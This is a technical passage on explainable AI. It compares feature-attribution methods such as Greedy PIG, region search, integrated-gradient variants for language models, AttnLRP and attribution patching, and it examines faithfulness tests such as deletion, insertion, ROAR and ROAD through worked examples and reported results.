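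Testing every feature separately is practical for 30 regions but not for single pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so the first greedy choice alone would take 150,528 runs of the network. Greedy PIG (path integrated gradients) uses IG to estimate all the gains at once. It runs IG and permanently sets the highest-scoring features to their real values. Then it runs IG again on the remaining features, with the partly filled input as the new baseline. Each feature keeps the score from the round that selected it.

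In the four-feature example, x1, x2 and x3 score 0.20 each in the first round and x4 scores 0.15. Suppose the algorithm selects one feature per round and breaks the tie in favour of x1. In the second round x1 is 1 along the whole path, so the bracket is already at its maximum and x2 and x3 score 0. The algorithm selects x4, which still scores 0.15. The two selected features give the full output of 0.75, compared with 0.6 for IG's top two.

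The recorded scores of 0.20, 0, 0 and 0.15 add up to 0.35, not 0.75, so completeness is lost. Within each round the IG scores still sum to the remaining change in output, but the algorithm discards the scores of the features it does not select. In the first round it discards 0.20 for x2 and 0.20 for x3, and both score 0 later. A user who needs a correct total can run the network after each round and record how much the output rose, which here gives 0.60 for x1 and 0.15 for x4.

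With five copies, Greedy PIG still picks x4 first, as IG does, because it corrects for redundancy only after it has selected one of the copies.

Axiotis and colleagues also describe a cheaper version, Sequential Gradient, which replaces the integral in each round with a single gradient at the current baseline. In this example it does better:

| Method | Order and scores, three copies | Order and scores, five copies |
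|---|---|---|
| Greedy PIG | x1 (0.20), x4 (0.15) | x4 (0.15), x1 (0.12) |
| Sequential Gradient | x1 (0.60), x4 (0.15) | x1 (0.60), x4 (0.15) |
| Greedy selection by actual gains | x1 (0.60), x4 (0.15) | x1 (0.60), x4 (0.15) |

At the baseline no copy is present, so the slope in x1 is the full 0.6 however many copies there are. The slope equals the actual gain from adding x1 because this function is linear in each feature separately. If a network were flat near the baseline and responded only further away from it, Sequential Gradient would underestimate a feature's effect, for the same reason that the gradient at the input does when the network is saturated.

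Greedy PIG's results also depend on how many features it selects per round. If it fixes two features at a time in the example, it selects two copies in the first round and does no better than IG. Ranking all 150,528 values of an image in 100 rounds means fixing about 1,500 at a time, and selecting one value does not lower the scores of redundant values in the same batch.

### How well Greedy PIG did in 2023

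The main experiment used 1,466 ImageNet images and MobileNetV2, a small classifier from 2018. Axiotis and colleagues kept the highest-scoring colour values, set the rest to grey and recorded the network's output as they increased the number kept. IG used 2,000 steps and Greedy PIG used 100 rounds of 20 steps, so both computed 2,000 gradients. The KL divergence in the last column measures how much the class probabilities differ from those for the full image.

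| Method | Area under the curve of the top class's probability (higher is better) | Area under the curve of the KL divergence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.67 |
| Smoothed IG | 0.443 | 1.14 |
| IG | 0.264 | 2.08 |
| Guided IG | 0.262 | 2.06 |
| Blur IG | 0.190 | 2.08 |

On ResNet50, the area for the top class was 0.926 with Greedy PIG and 0.394 with IG. For one picture of a tabby cat, the model gave the correct class a probability of 0.9973 when shown the top 15,000 values (a tenth of the image) ranked by Greedy PIG, and 0.00003 when shown the top 15,000 ranked by IG.

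These gaps are much larger than any between the IG variants, but Greedy PIG optimises the first area directly by searching for pixels that give a high output on a grey background, so its win there is unsurprising. The ranking also put the other methods at a disadvantage, because Axiotis and colleagues sorted the features by the absolute value of their scores. IG gives many pixels large negative scores, and keeping those pixels lowers the output, whereas Greedy PIG returned no negative scores in practice. Blur IG had a further disadvantage because its scores explain the change from a blurred image, not a grey one.

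Two other tests are less circular. One, the pointing game, joins four images of different classes into a two-by-two grid and has each method explain one class at a time. A method succeeds if most of its top 15,000 attribution values lie in that class's quarter. In 100 cases from 25 grids, Greedy PIG succeeded 83 per cent of the time and IG 66 per cent. With that many cases, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

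The other test selected columns for a whole dataset, Criteo's records of ad clicks. The team trained new networks on only the selected columns, so a selection that merely exploited a quirk of the original network would have gained little. With five columns, the validation loss was 0.4723 for Greedy PIG and 0.4827 for IG. With thirty, the losses were 0.4509 and 0.4533. Sequential Gradient performed about as well as Greedy PIG, with losses of 0.4728 and 0.4508. The paper gives no margins of error for these losses.

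Axiotis and colleagues also used Greedy PIG on neural networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It could remove more than half of the graph's links with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Selecting regions with a designed score

When a method selects regions instead of pixels, there are few enough candidates to measure every marginal gain directly. *Less is More*, the 2024 paper by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, divides the image into small patches and ranks them with an existing attribution map. It groups patches of similar rank into regions, so the patches in a region may be scattered across the image. This gives 98 regions of eight patches each for faces and 25 regions of four patches each for birds.

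The greedy search adds one region at a time and scores each candidate set by the sum of four terms. The confidence term comes from a second network, trained to estimate its own uncertainty, and is meant to keep the selected set close to natural images. The effectiveness term adds up the distance from each selected region to the most similar other region in the set. The consistency term measures how well the selected regions match a target, which is either the network's internal features for the whole image or the class's weights in the last layer. The collaboration term is higher when the rest of the image matches that target less.

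The paper left out each term in turn. The table shows the insertion score on 2,000 faces and 600 birds (higher is better):

| Term left out | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.726 |
| Confidence | 0.574 | 0.717 |
| Effectiveness | 0.262 | 0.723 |
| Consistency | 0.571 | 0.675 |
| Collaboration | 0.575 | 0.709 |

On faces, the effectiveness term contributes nearly all of the performance, reaching 0.562 by itself. This is odd for an explanation of a prediction, because the term only compares regions with one another and never uses the target. The term also isn't monotone. Two regions at a distance of 1 from each other score 2, and adding an exact copy of one lowers the total to 1. The paper's proof of submodularity assumes that such losses are small. For the other three terms, it assumes regions so small that the differences between their marginal gains are negligible, which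 is doubtful when a region covers 4 per cent of the image.

The results depend heavily on the map used to form the regions. The best map came from HSIC-Attribution, which masks random parts of the image and measures how strongly the output depends on each part. The search raised that map's insertion score on birds from 0.684 to 0.726, but only from 0.569 to 0.575 on one set of faces and from 0.669 to 0.671 on another. With a plain grid of 100 patches instead of a map, the search scored 0.616 on birds, below the 0.684 that HSIC-Attribution scored without any search.

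Chen, Zhang and colleagues also used the method to look for the causes of mistakes. For 400 misclassified bird images, they searched for regions that raised the probability of the correct class. As they added regions, the peak probability averaged 0.451, compared with 0.249 when they added regions in the order of the HSIC-Attribution map. The regions not yet added at the peak may have misled the network.

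The search's drawback is the number of network runs it needs. For m regions, it evaluates m + (m − 1) + ... + 1 = m(m + 1)/2 sets, which is 325 for 25 regions and 4,851 for 98. Each set needs three runs, one on the selected regions, one on the rest of the image and one of the confidence network, so a bird takes about 1,000 runs and a face about 14,500. By comparison, IG with 300 steps computes 300 gradients.

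### Detectors and multimodal models

In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, the same group (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extended the search to models that locate objects and kept only two terms. To compute the clue score for a set of visible regions, they multiply each proposed box's overlap with the target box by the detector's confidence in the target class, then take the highest product. The collaboration score is 1 minus the highest product for the rest of the image. With the usual 100 regions, the search evaluates 5,050 sets, which takes about 10,000 detector runs for one object.

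On Grounding DINO, the method's insertion score for the common objects of MS COCO was 23.7 per cent higher than that of D-RISE, which uses random masks. The paper reports faithfulness gains of 31.6 per cent for the rare objects of LVIS and 20.1 per cent for RefCOCO, where the model finds an object from a phrase. For Florence-2, the gain on RefCOCO was 66.9 per cent. The Florence-2 figure for MS COCO is unreliable because it is 50.7 per cent in the abstract and 102.9 per cent in the introduction.

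In the heat map from this search, the first region gets the top score, and each later region gets the previous region's score minus the size of its own marginal gain. A region that adds nothing therefore gets the same score as the region before it. In the four-feature example, the search selects x1, x4, x2 and x3 in that order, with gains of 0.6, 0.3, 0 and 0.6. The last gain is 0.6 because the score is two-sided. Scaled from 0 to 1, the map gives 1 to x1, 0.67 to x4, 0.67 to x2 and 0 to x3, even though x1, x2 and x3 have identical roles.

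*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) applies the approach to models that write text about an image, looking for the image regions behind each generated token. Its objective adds up the scores of the first region, the first two, the first three and so on, so a good order has to score well at every length.

PhaseWin, by Gu and colleagues, needs fewer model runs than a full greedy search, which rescores every remaining region after each choice. PhaseWin scans all the remaining regions only at the start of a phase and accepts the best one. It sets aside regions whose gain is below a fixed fraction of the best region's gain and compares the most promising ones more carefully in a small window. The number of runs then grows in proportion to the number of regions instead of its square. In tests on classifiers, detectors and captions written by Qwen-2.5-VL, Gu and colleagues report only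 a small loss of faithfulness compared with the full search.

They justify the shortcut by assuming that regions fall into blocks, where the first region selected from a block brings most of the gain and the others add little. This assumption describes redundancy well, but it does not fit their two-sided score, because the last redundant copy selected can add as much as the first.

### Unnatural subsets and hidden alternatives

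As with the nearly blank images of Carter and colleagues, a search that tries thousands of subsets may find one that triggers the class by accident. A small function shows how such a subset can misdescribe the original prediction:

f(x) = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2·(1 − x3)

With all three features present, the output is 0.5 because x3 cancels the effect of x2. A search for the two features that give the highest output selects x1 and x2, which give 1, even though removing x2 from the full input leaves the output at 0.5.

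The score that compares all class probabilities helps here because it penalises a subset that is more confident than the full input, but it does not make the subset a natural input. Larger regions give the search fewer subsets to try. On the misclassified birds, the highest confidence that *Less is More* found without an attribution map rose from 0.451 with a grid of 25 patches to 0.547 with 144, as we would expect if some of the success came simply from having more subsets to try.

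The confidence term answers the objection most directly, but little evidence supports it. Leaving it out hardly changed the results, and giving it 20 times the weight cut the insertion score on birds from 0.726 to 0.598. Neither result shows whether the selected sets became more natural. When features are selected for a whole dataset, as with the Criteo columns, retraining on them is a better check, though it tests whether those features carry information, not how the original network used them.

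The other objection is that showing a single subset leaves out others that are equally good. In the four-feature example, either of the other copies could replace x1 in the pair with x4, and which pair the user sees may depend on the order in which the software stores the features.

A user who wants the alternatives can hold one of the selected features at the baseline and search again. In the example, removing x1 makes x2 and x4 the best pair, with an output of 0.75. Removing x2 as well makes x3 and x4 the best pair, again with 0.75. Removing x3 too leaves only 0.15, so there were three interchangeable copies. Each alternative requires another search, and the user has to decide which feature of each subset to remove. Removing x4 instead of x1 would leave an output of 0.6 and show only that x4 has no substitute.

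## Applying the methods to language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which can't be varied by small amounts to see how the output changes. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with its embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base, a text model from 2018. Gradients exist for these numbers, so IG gives each token 768 scores. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) describes the usual practice, which is to add up each token's scores.

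Suppose an embedding is (2, −1), the baseline is zero and the average gradient along the path is (0.3, 0.5). The coordinate scores are 0.6 and −0.5, which sum to a token score of 0.1. Using the length of the score vector instead would give 0.78, but would make every token's score positive and break completeness. Rotating the axes of the embedding space also leaves the sum unchanged, which matters because single coordinates have no fixed meaning.

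### Paths and baselines for words

The straight line from the embedding of "good" to the baseline passes through points that correspond to no word, and the model wasn't trained on such vectors. Discretized IG (Sanyal and Ren) replaces the line with a path that stays near real words. It searches the current word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. If a coordinate of the anchor doesn't lie between the original embedding and the baseline, the method replaces it with a value a small step towards the baseline. The adjusted vector is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor.

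Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three collections of film reviews. They removed the top-scoring fifth of the words and recorded the change in the log-probability of the predicted class, where a lower number is better. Discretized IG beat IG and three other gradient-based methods in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The search for good anchors seems to have mattered less than one would expect. With DistilBERT on the IMDB reviews, IG scored −0.446, Discretized IG with anchors picked at random from the whole vocabulary scored −0.834, and the best version of Discretized IG scored −0.878.

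The choice of baseline may matter more than the path. The usual baseline is the embedding of the padding token, a filler that brings short texts up to a common length. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that training never adjusts this embedding, so it could happen to lie close to a word with a definite meaning. He prefers the mask token, which stands in for hidden words during BERT's training. With this baseline, plain IG beat Discretized IG on the same measure in all nine combinations. These are the results for the SST2 reviews:

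| Model | IG | Discretized IG | Sequential IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | −1.96 | −1.69 | −2.02 |
| RoBERTa | −1.44 | −0.82 | −1.62 |
| BERT | −0.98 | −0.78 | −1.19 |

Sequential IG, Enguehard's own method, moves one word at a time from the mask to its real embedding and keeps all the others fixed, so the sentence keeps most of its meaning along the way. The scores for word i then sum to

F(x) − F(x with word i masked)

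Enguehard presents this as a form of completeness, but it also makes the integral unnecessary. The right-hand side is the leave-one-out score, the drop in output when one word is masked, and computing it takes one extra run of the model per word. Sequential IG with 50 steps computes 50 gradients per word to approximate the same number. It then divides all scores in a sentence by a common factor, which doesn't change their order. With BERT, it took about five days to run on 2,000 IMDB reviews.

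Sequential IG therefore handles redundancy as badly as leave-one-out does. In a review that calls a film "superb", "moving" and "brilliant", all three words may score zero, whereas IG would divide the credit among them.

Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, propose another path that stays near real words and report gains on almost all their measures for sentiment and question answering. GPT-type models have no mask token, so their users still have to choose padding, zeros or some other stand-in as the baseline.

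### Attributing a generated answer

A chatbot predicts each token of its answer from the prompt and the tokens already written. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Because IG is linear, it can explain this sum directly, with one backward pass per step of the path. Computing separate scores for each of 200 answer tokens takes about 200 times as many. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) stresses that both the computation and the testing of scores have to cover every generation step.

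Attributing an output token directly to the prompt misses influence that passes through earlier output tokens. Suppose a prompt describes 3 boxes of 4 pens at 2 dollars each, and the model writes "12 pens" and then "24 dollars". The model may compute the 24 from its own 12 and the 2 in the prompt, in which case the 3 and the 4 get no direct credit. An attribution graph includes this indirect influence by also attributing the 12 to the prompt. If the 12 gets 70 per cent of the credit for the 24 and the 2 gets 30 per cent, and the 3 and the 4 each get half the credit for the 12, then the 3, the 4 and the 2 get 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the credit for the 24. This multiplication assumes that influence passes through the intermediate tokens in proportion, which may not be true in a nonlinear model.

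*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested such a method, CAGE, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B. The test replaced sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentences, and measured how fast the probability of the original output fell. In two sets of 40 comparisons, CAGE improved on direct attribution every time, by an average of 11 per cent in one set and 16 per cent in the other. The improvement held across five underlying attribution methods, so it probably comes from following the chain.

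When the prompt includes an image, the scores also have to divide credit between image and text. VTRACE, from *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), computes the token scores once from saved internal states. It then runs the model again with replaced image or prompt embeddings, and uses this step only to set the balance between image and text.

### Why transformers distort gradients

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Their attention layers replace each token's vector with a weighted average of value vectors, which are computed from the tokens it can attend to. A softmax computes the weights from the same tokens. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified these attention layers, together with layer normalisation, as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable.

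Attention multiplies one function of the input by another. For a product of two linear functions, such as x·x, input-times-gradient gives 2x², twice the output. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove that this doubling happens whenever both factors satisfy a form of completeness that counts the network's constant terms as inputs.

Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its own entries, so doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, and the gradient in that direction is close to zero. For a centred vector with variance v, the input-times-gradient attributions add up to only a fraction ε/(v + ε) of the output, where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This fraction is about one millionth when v = 1 and ε = 0.000001.

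IG satisfies completeness even here, but the numerical sum can miss nearly all of the change in output. On a path from a zero vector, 99.5 per cent of the change in this normalisation layer's output occurs in the first hundredth of the path. Fifty evenly spaced steps, each using the gradient at its far end, would capture about 0.3 per cent of the total change. A whole transformer also has connections that bypass the normalisation, so the error will usually be smaller, but checking the completeness gap is essential.

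LibraGrad and AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, leave the model's predictions alone and change the backward pass:

| Operation | LibraGrad | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights times values | Treats the weights as constants, so all credit goes through the values | Gives half to the weights and half to the values |
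| Softmax that computes the weights | Passes no credit | Uses a linear approximation whose constant term absorbs some credit |
| Normalisation | Treats the divisor as a constant | Passes the credit on unchanged, with the same effect |
| Product of two parallel branches | Halves the gradient of each | Gives half to each |

Achtibat and colleagues compared methods on models from 2022 and 2023. For LLaMa 2-7b, they replaced tokens in order of relevance, once from the top and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two output curves. For Mixtral, they counted how often the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer to a question about a text. Higher is better throughout:

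| Method | LLaMa 2, next word | LLaMa 2, film reviews | Mixtral, question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | −2.22 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| IG | 4.05 | 1.23 | 0.68 |
| AttnLRP | 10.93 | 2.50 | 0.96 |

SmoothGrad did worse than random scores on the first task (−0.07), so averaging over noise did not fix the gradients. Numerical error of the kind just described could explain part of IG's deficit.

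Mehri and colleagues tested LibraGrad only on image models. On a standard vision transformer, it raised each of the eight gradient-based methods' average score across four datasets in their main comparison, though only from 37.0 to 38.1 for input-times-gradient. On X-ray images, it lowered that method's score from 25.5 to 21.6, so the improvement is not as universal as the paper's title suggests.

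Both approaches lack a property that IG has. Myana and colleagues point out that modified backward passes need careful interpretation, while exact gradients describe the model as deployed. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves that AttnLRP violates Implementation Invariance. For example, x1·x2·x3 at (2, 3, 4) equals 24 whichever pair is multiplied first, but the AttnLRP scores depend on the order because each multiplication splits the credit in half. Multiplying x1 and x2 first gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying x2 and x3 first gives 12, 6 and 6. IG with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases.

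You and colleagues also measured how well the scores agreed with leave-one-out scores on BERT. The correlation was −0.05 for IG, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for CP-LRP on SST2-type sentences, and 0.00, 0.25 and 0.26 on the longer IMDB reviews. CP-LRP is the method of "XAI for Transformers" and, like LibraGrad, passes credit only through the values.

Their own results suggest, though, that leave-one-out is a doubtful standard for long texts. They also removed tokens cumulatively, from the top and from the bottom of each ranking, and compared the effects. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14 at separating important from unimportant tokens, against 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. Redundancy would explain this, since reviewers usually express their verdict many times in a long review. IG scored −0.72, so it did badly by this measure too.

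### From input tokens to internal components

The same mathematics can score components of the model instead of parts of the input. These components are typically attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) and MLP blocks (the feed-forward layers between attention layers). Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. A researcher runs the model on an original prompt and on a patch prompt that differs in one respect, then repeats the original run with one component's activation copied from the patch run. The component's effect is the resulting change in the output measure L.

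Patching every component separately takes one run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

effect of n ≈ (n_patch − n_original) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken in the original run. This is a first-order Taylor estimate. It equals input-times-gradient with the patch activation as the baseline and the sign reversed, so it fails in the same ways, including under saturation.

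The natural remedy is to average the gradient over several points between the two runs. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) does this for the connections between components. It moves the prompt's embeddings from the patch version to the original in m steps, averages the gradient at the receiving end of each connection, and multiplies this average by the change in the sending component's output. All connections share the same m backward passes. The scores need not satisfy completeness, because activations inside the model generally don't move in straight lines when the embeddings do.

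Scoring how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next takes more computation. A commenter on the Apollo Research post estimates that ablating every connection between two layers with d features each takes d² forward passes, while IG takes d times the number of steps. For d = 768 and 50 steps, that is about 590,000 passes for ablation and 38,400 for IG. The post leaves the choice of baseline open. If each layer's baseline is its average activation, the credits don't add up from layer to layer, because a nonlinear layer's average output usually differs from its output for the average input.

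*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) needs about as much computation as plain attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its rules treat attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants, as LibraGrad does. The evaluation used 100 pairs of prompts of the form "Then, Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Tom". The patch prompt swapped the two people's roles. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models, the largest of which was Qwen2-7B.

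In a separate test on subject–verb agreement, RelP found circuits (groups of components that together produce a behaviour) about as faithful as those found with IG, using less computation. This test used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and the prompts in the first test came from three sentence templates, so the results may not carry over to other tasks.

### Components that compensate for one another

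Matching activation patching closely is useful only if patching one component at a time measures the right thing. Three attention heads that supply the same name are redundant, like the three copies in the four-feature example, so an accurate approximation of activation patching will miss all three. IG still credits each head if their outputs grow together along the path.

Language models can also contain backup heads, which do little until another head stops working. Suppose a main head adds h to the score of the correct answer and a backup head adds 0.7·(1 − h). When h = 1, the main head supplies the entire score of 1. Removing it lowers the score by only 0.3, to 0.7, and the gradient with respect to h is also 0.3. Interpretability researchers call this compensation self-repair.

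Normalisation can cause compensation without any backup. Suppose the vector that enters the final normalisation is (2, 2), only the first coordinate supports the answer, and one head supplied half of that coordinate. Dividing by the vector's length gives the answer a score of 2/2.83 = 0.71. There are three ways to measure the head's effect:

| Measure | Effect of the head |
|---|---|
| Removal with the divisor held at 2.83 | 0.35 |
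| Actual removal, which shrinks the divisor to 2.24 | 0.26 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.18 |

Removing the head measures only about three quarters of its direct contribution of 0.35, because removal also shrinks the divisor, which enlarges what remains. The gradient gives only half. Rules that treat the divisor as a constant recover the full 0.35, but they no longer predict the effect of removing the head.

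The right correction depends on the purpose. To find out what produced a particular answer, a researcher can remove a head while holding all later components at their original values. In the example above, this gives the main head its full score of 1. To disable a behaviour, the researcher has to remove the main head and its backups together. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs, so testing every pair is laborious and testing larger groups is infeasible. Greedy selection takes less computation. The researcher removes the highest-scoring head, runs the model again so that any backups become active, and recomputes the scores of the remaining heads.

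## Tests that remove features and watch the output

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by removing features from the input and recording how the model's output changes. If a map correctly identifies the important features, the output should fall quickly when the highest-scoring ones are removed and stay high when only those remain. A map can meet one of these requirements and fail the other.

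### The main tests

Let S_k be the k highest-scoring features and U the set of all features. In the input x_S, the features in S keep their real values and all others take a replacement value, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy. With L steps, the two most common scores are

Deletion = 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0..L} f(x_{U∖S_k})

Insertion = 1/(L+1) · Σ_{k=0..L} f(x_{S_k})

The deletion and insertion scores are the average heights of two curves. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Some papers instead report the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is f(x) minus the deletion score. Researchers can also remove the lowest-scoring features first and check whether the output stays high. If the replacement values are the same, this traces the insertion curve backwards.

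For text, it is common to test a single set R, such as the top fifth of the words:

Sufficiency(R) = f(x) − f(x_R)

Comprehensiveness(R) = f(x) − f(x_{U∖R})

A low sufficiency score is good, despite the name, because it means R alone nearly reproduces the output. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls without R.

Infidelity, which Decker and colleagues minimised when they chose weights for maps, uses the scores themselves and not just their order. For scores a_i and random changes I to the input, it is

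Infidelity(a) = E_I[(Σ_i a_i·I_i − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²]

If every feature is either 0 or 1, setting I_i = 1 removes feature i. Lower is better.

The softmax information curve is an insertion test for images that starts from a blurred copy. After each step, it plots the class probability against the compressed file size of the partly restored image, each as a fraction of its value for the full image. The score is the area under this curve. File size is a proxy for information, so restoring a patch of fine detail counts as adding more information than restoring the same number of pixels of clear sky.

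### How redundancy reverses the verdict

In the four-feature example, any one of x1, x2 and x3 supplies 0.6 of the output of 0.75, and x4 adds 0.15. IG ranks the features x1, x2, x3, x4, if we break the ties between the copies by number. Selection by marginal gain ranks them x1, x4, x2, x3. The table shows the output when only the top features are present and when only they are absent:

| Top features | Only these present, IG's order | Only these present, marginal-gain order | These removed, IG's order | These removed, marginal-gain order |
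|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Keeping two features yields 0.60 with IG's order and 0.75 with the marginal-gain order, so the marginal-gain order does better on this test. IG's order does better when three features are deleted, because it lowers the output by 0.60, while the marginal-gain order leaves x3 in place and lowers it by only 0.15. The marginal-gain order also has the better average score for insertion, and IG's order has the better average score for deletion.

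Many papers, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), subtract the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single score. Here the result is 0.03 for both orders, so they appear equally faithful, even though one does better on insertion and the other on deletion.

Tests that remove one feature at a time do worse. The drops in output are (0, 0, 0, 0.15), the same as the plain gradient's scores, so the gradient gets a perfect infidelity of 0 even though it gives the copies no credit, while IG gets 0.03. If the test removed all four features at once, IG's infidelity would be 0 and the gradient's would be 0.36.

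*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) examines a related measure, the correlation between the features' scores and the drops in output when each feature is removed on its own. In the example, this correlation is 1 for the gradient and −1, the worst possible value, for IG, because IG gives its lowest score to the only feature whose removal lowers the output.

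### Unnatural inputs and retraining

When a test greys out part of a photograph, a classifier's output may fall because evidence is missing or because the image is unlike those it saw in training. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this second effect. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. A new network trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so the images still contained most of the information, but the original network could not use it.

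Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains new networks. For each attribution method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour, and trained five ResNet-50 networks from scratch on each modified dataset. The better the method, the lower the new networks' accuracy should be. They tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels. In total, they created 540 modified datasets and trained 2,700 networks.

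The plain gradient, IG and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random removal on any dataset or at any level of removal, and no better than an edge detector that ignores the network. Averaging over 15 noisy copies of the input with SmoothGrad did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random removal on all three datasets. The methods performed almost equally in the reverse test.

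The gradient and IG did poorly partly because their scores are signed. Squaring the scores, without any averaging, made both methods slightly better than random. Squaring can change a ranking only by moving strongly negative pixels towards the top, so the unsquared versions must have left those pixels in the image. But this explains little of the lead of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain the rest.

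Two later studies repeated ROAR on the small images of CIFAR-10. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), removing pixels in the order IG ranked them did not lower accuracy until 70 per cent were gone. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also found that IG did poorly, and concluded that a method still needs to be benchmarked even if it satisfies axioms such as completeness.

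### What a retrained network measures

Retraining removes the problem of unnatural inputs, so Sarpong and Commey count ROAR among the more defensible tests. But a new network can learn to use whatever evidence remains, including copies that the original network ignored.

The earlier model uses height in inches and ignores the centimetres, so a faithful map credits only the inches. When ROAR removes the inches, the new network learns to use the centimetres instead and its accuracy stays the same, which makes the map look worthless. A map that wrongly divides the credit between the two columns may cause both to be removed, so accuracy falls and the unfaithful map scores higher.

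Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is gone. They recommend testing several levels of removal, since a sudden drop would reveal a group of redundant features. They used artificial data with 16 features, of which only 4 were informative, and a ranking that put those 4 last. With retraining, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the features were gone. Without retraining, it fell early, which made the worst possible ranking look good. A sudden drop does not show which of the redundant features the original model used.

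For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that ROAR concerns the features that matter for a model's accuracy, which may differ from those behind a specific prediction. In that paper's tests on tabular data, the curves were nearly straight lines, which made it hard to compare methods.

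Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that a map can get a better ROAR score if it doesn't depend on the model. Suppose the correct label is the first of two coin flips, and half of all models rely on the first flip and half on the second. A faithful map highlights the flip that its model uses, so in half of the cases ROAR removes the second flip and leaves the first, which still gives the label. A map that always highlights the first flip scores better, even though it carries no information about the model.

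### When the shape of the hole gives the answer away

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) warned that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. For example, suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map highlights the object, so removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole where the object was, and the new network can infer the answer from the hole's location. Accuracy doesn't fall, so ROAR gives a good map a poor score.

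Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on only the masks, which are black-and-white patterns showing which pixels a method had selected. With masks from smoothed IG, the classifier reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for one that saw the full images.

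They describe the leak with mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A tells us about B. For the altered image x′, the class C and the mask M,

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The test is meant to measure only the first term on the right, the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known. The second term is the information in the mask's shape. The third term would cancel the second if the altered image did not reveal the mask, but a block of constant colour reveals it completely, so the third term is zero and the second remains.

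ROAD (remove and debias) fills in removed pixels so that the gaps are hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each diagonal one. When some neighbours are also missing, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the regularity of the filled-in values. This works because adjacent pixels in photographs are usually similar. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that relying on this similarity limits ROAD to images, so it can't be used for tables or text.

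Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under each version of the test and compared the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation:

| Rankings compared | Constant colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Highest-scoring first and lowest-scoring first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, highest-scoring first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
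| With and without retraining, lowest-scoring first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

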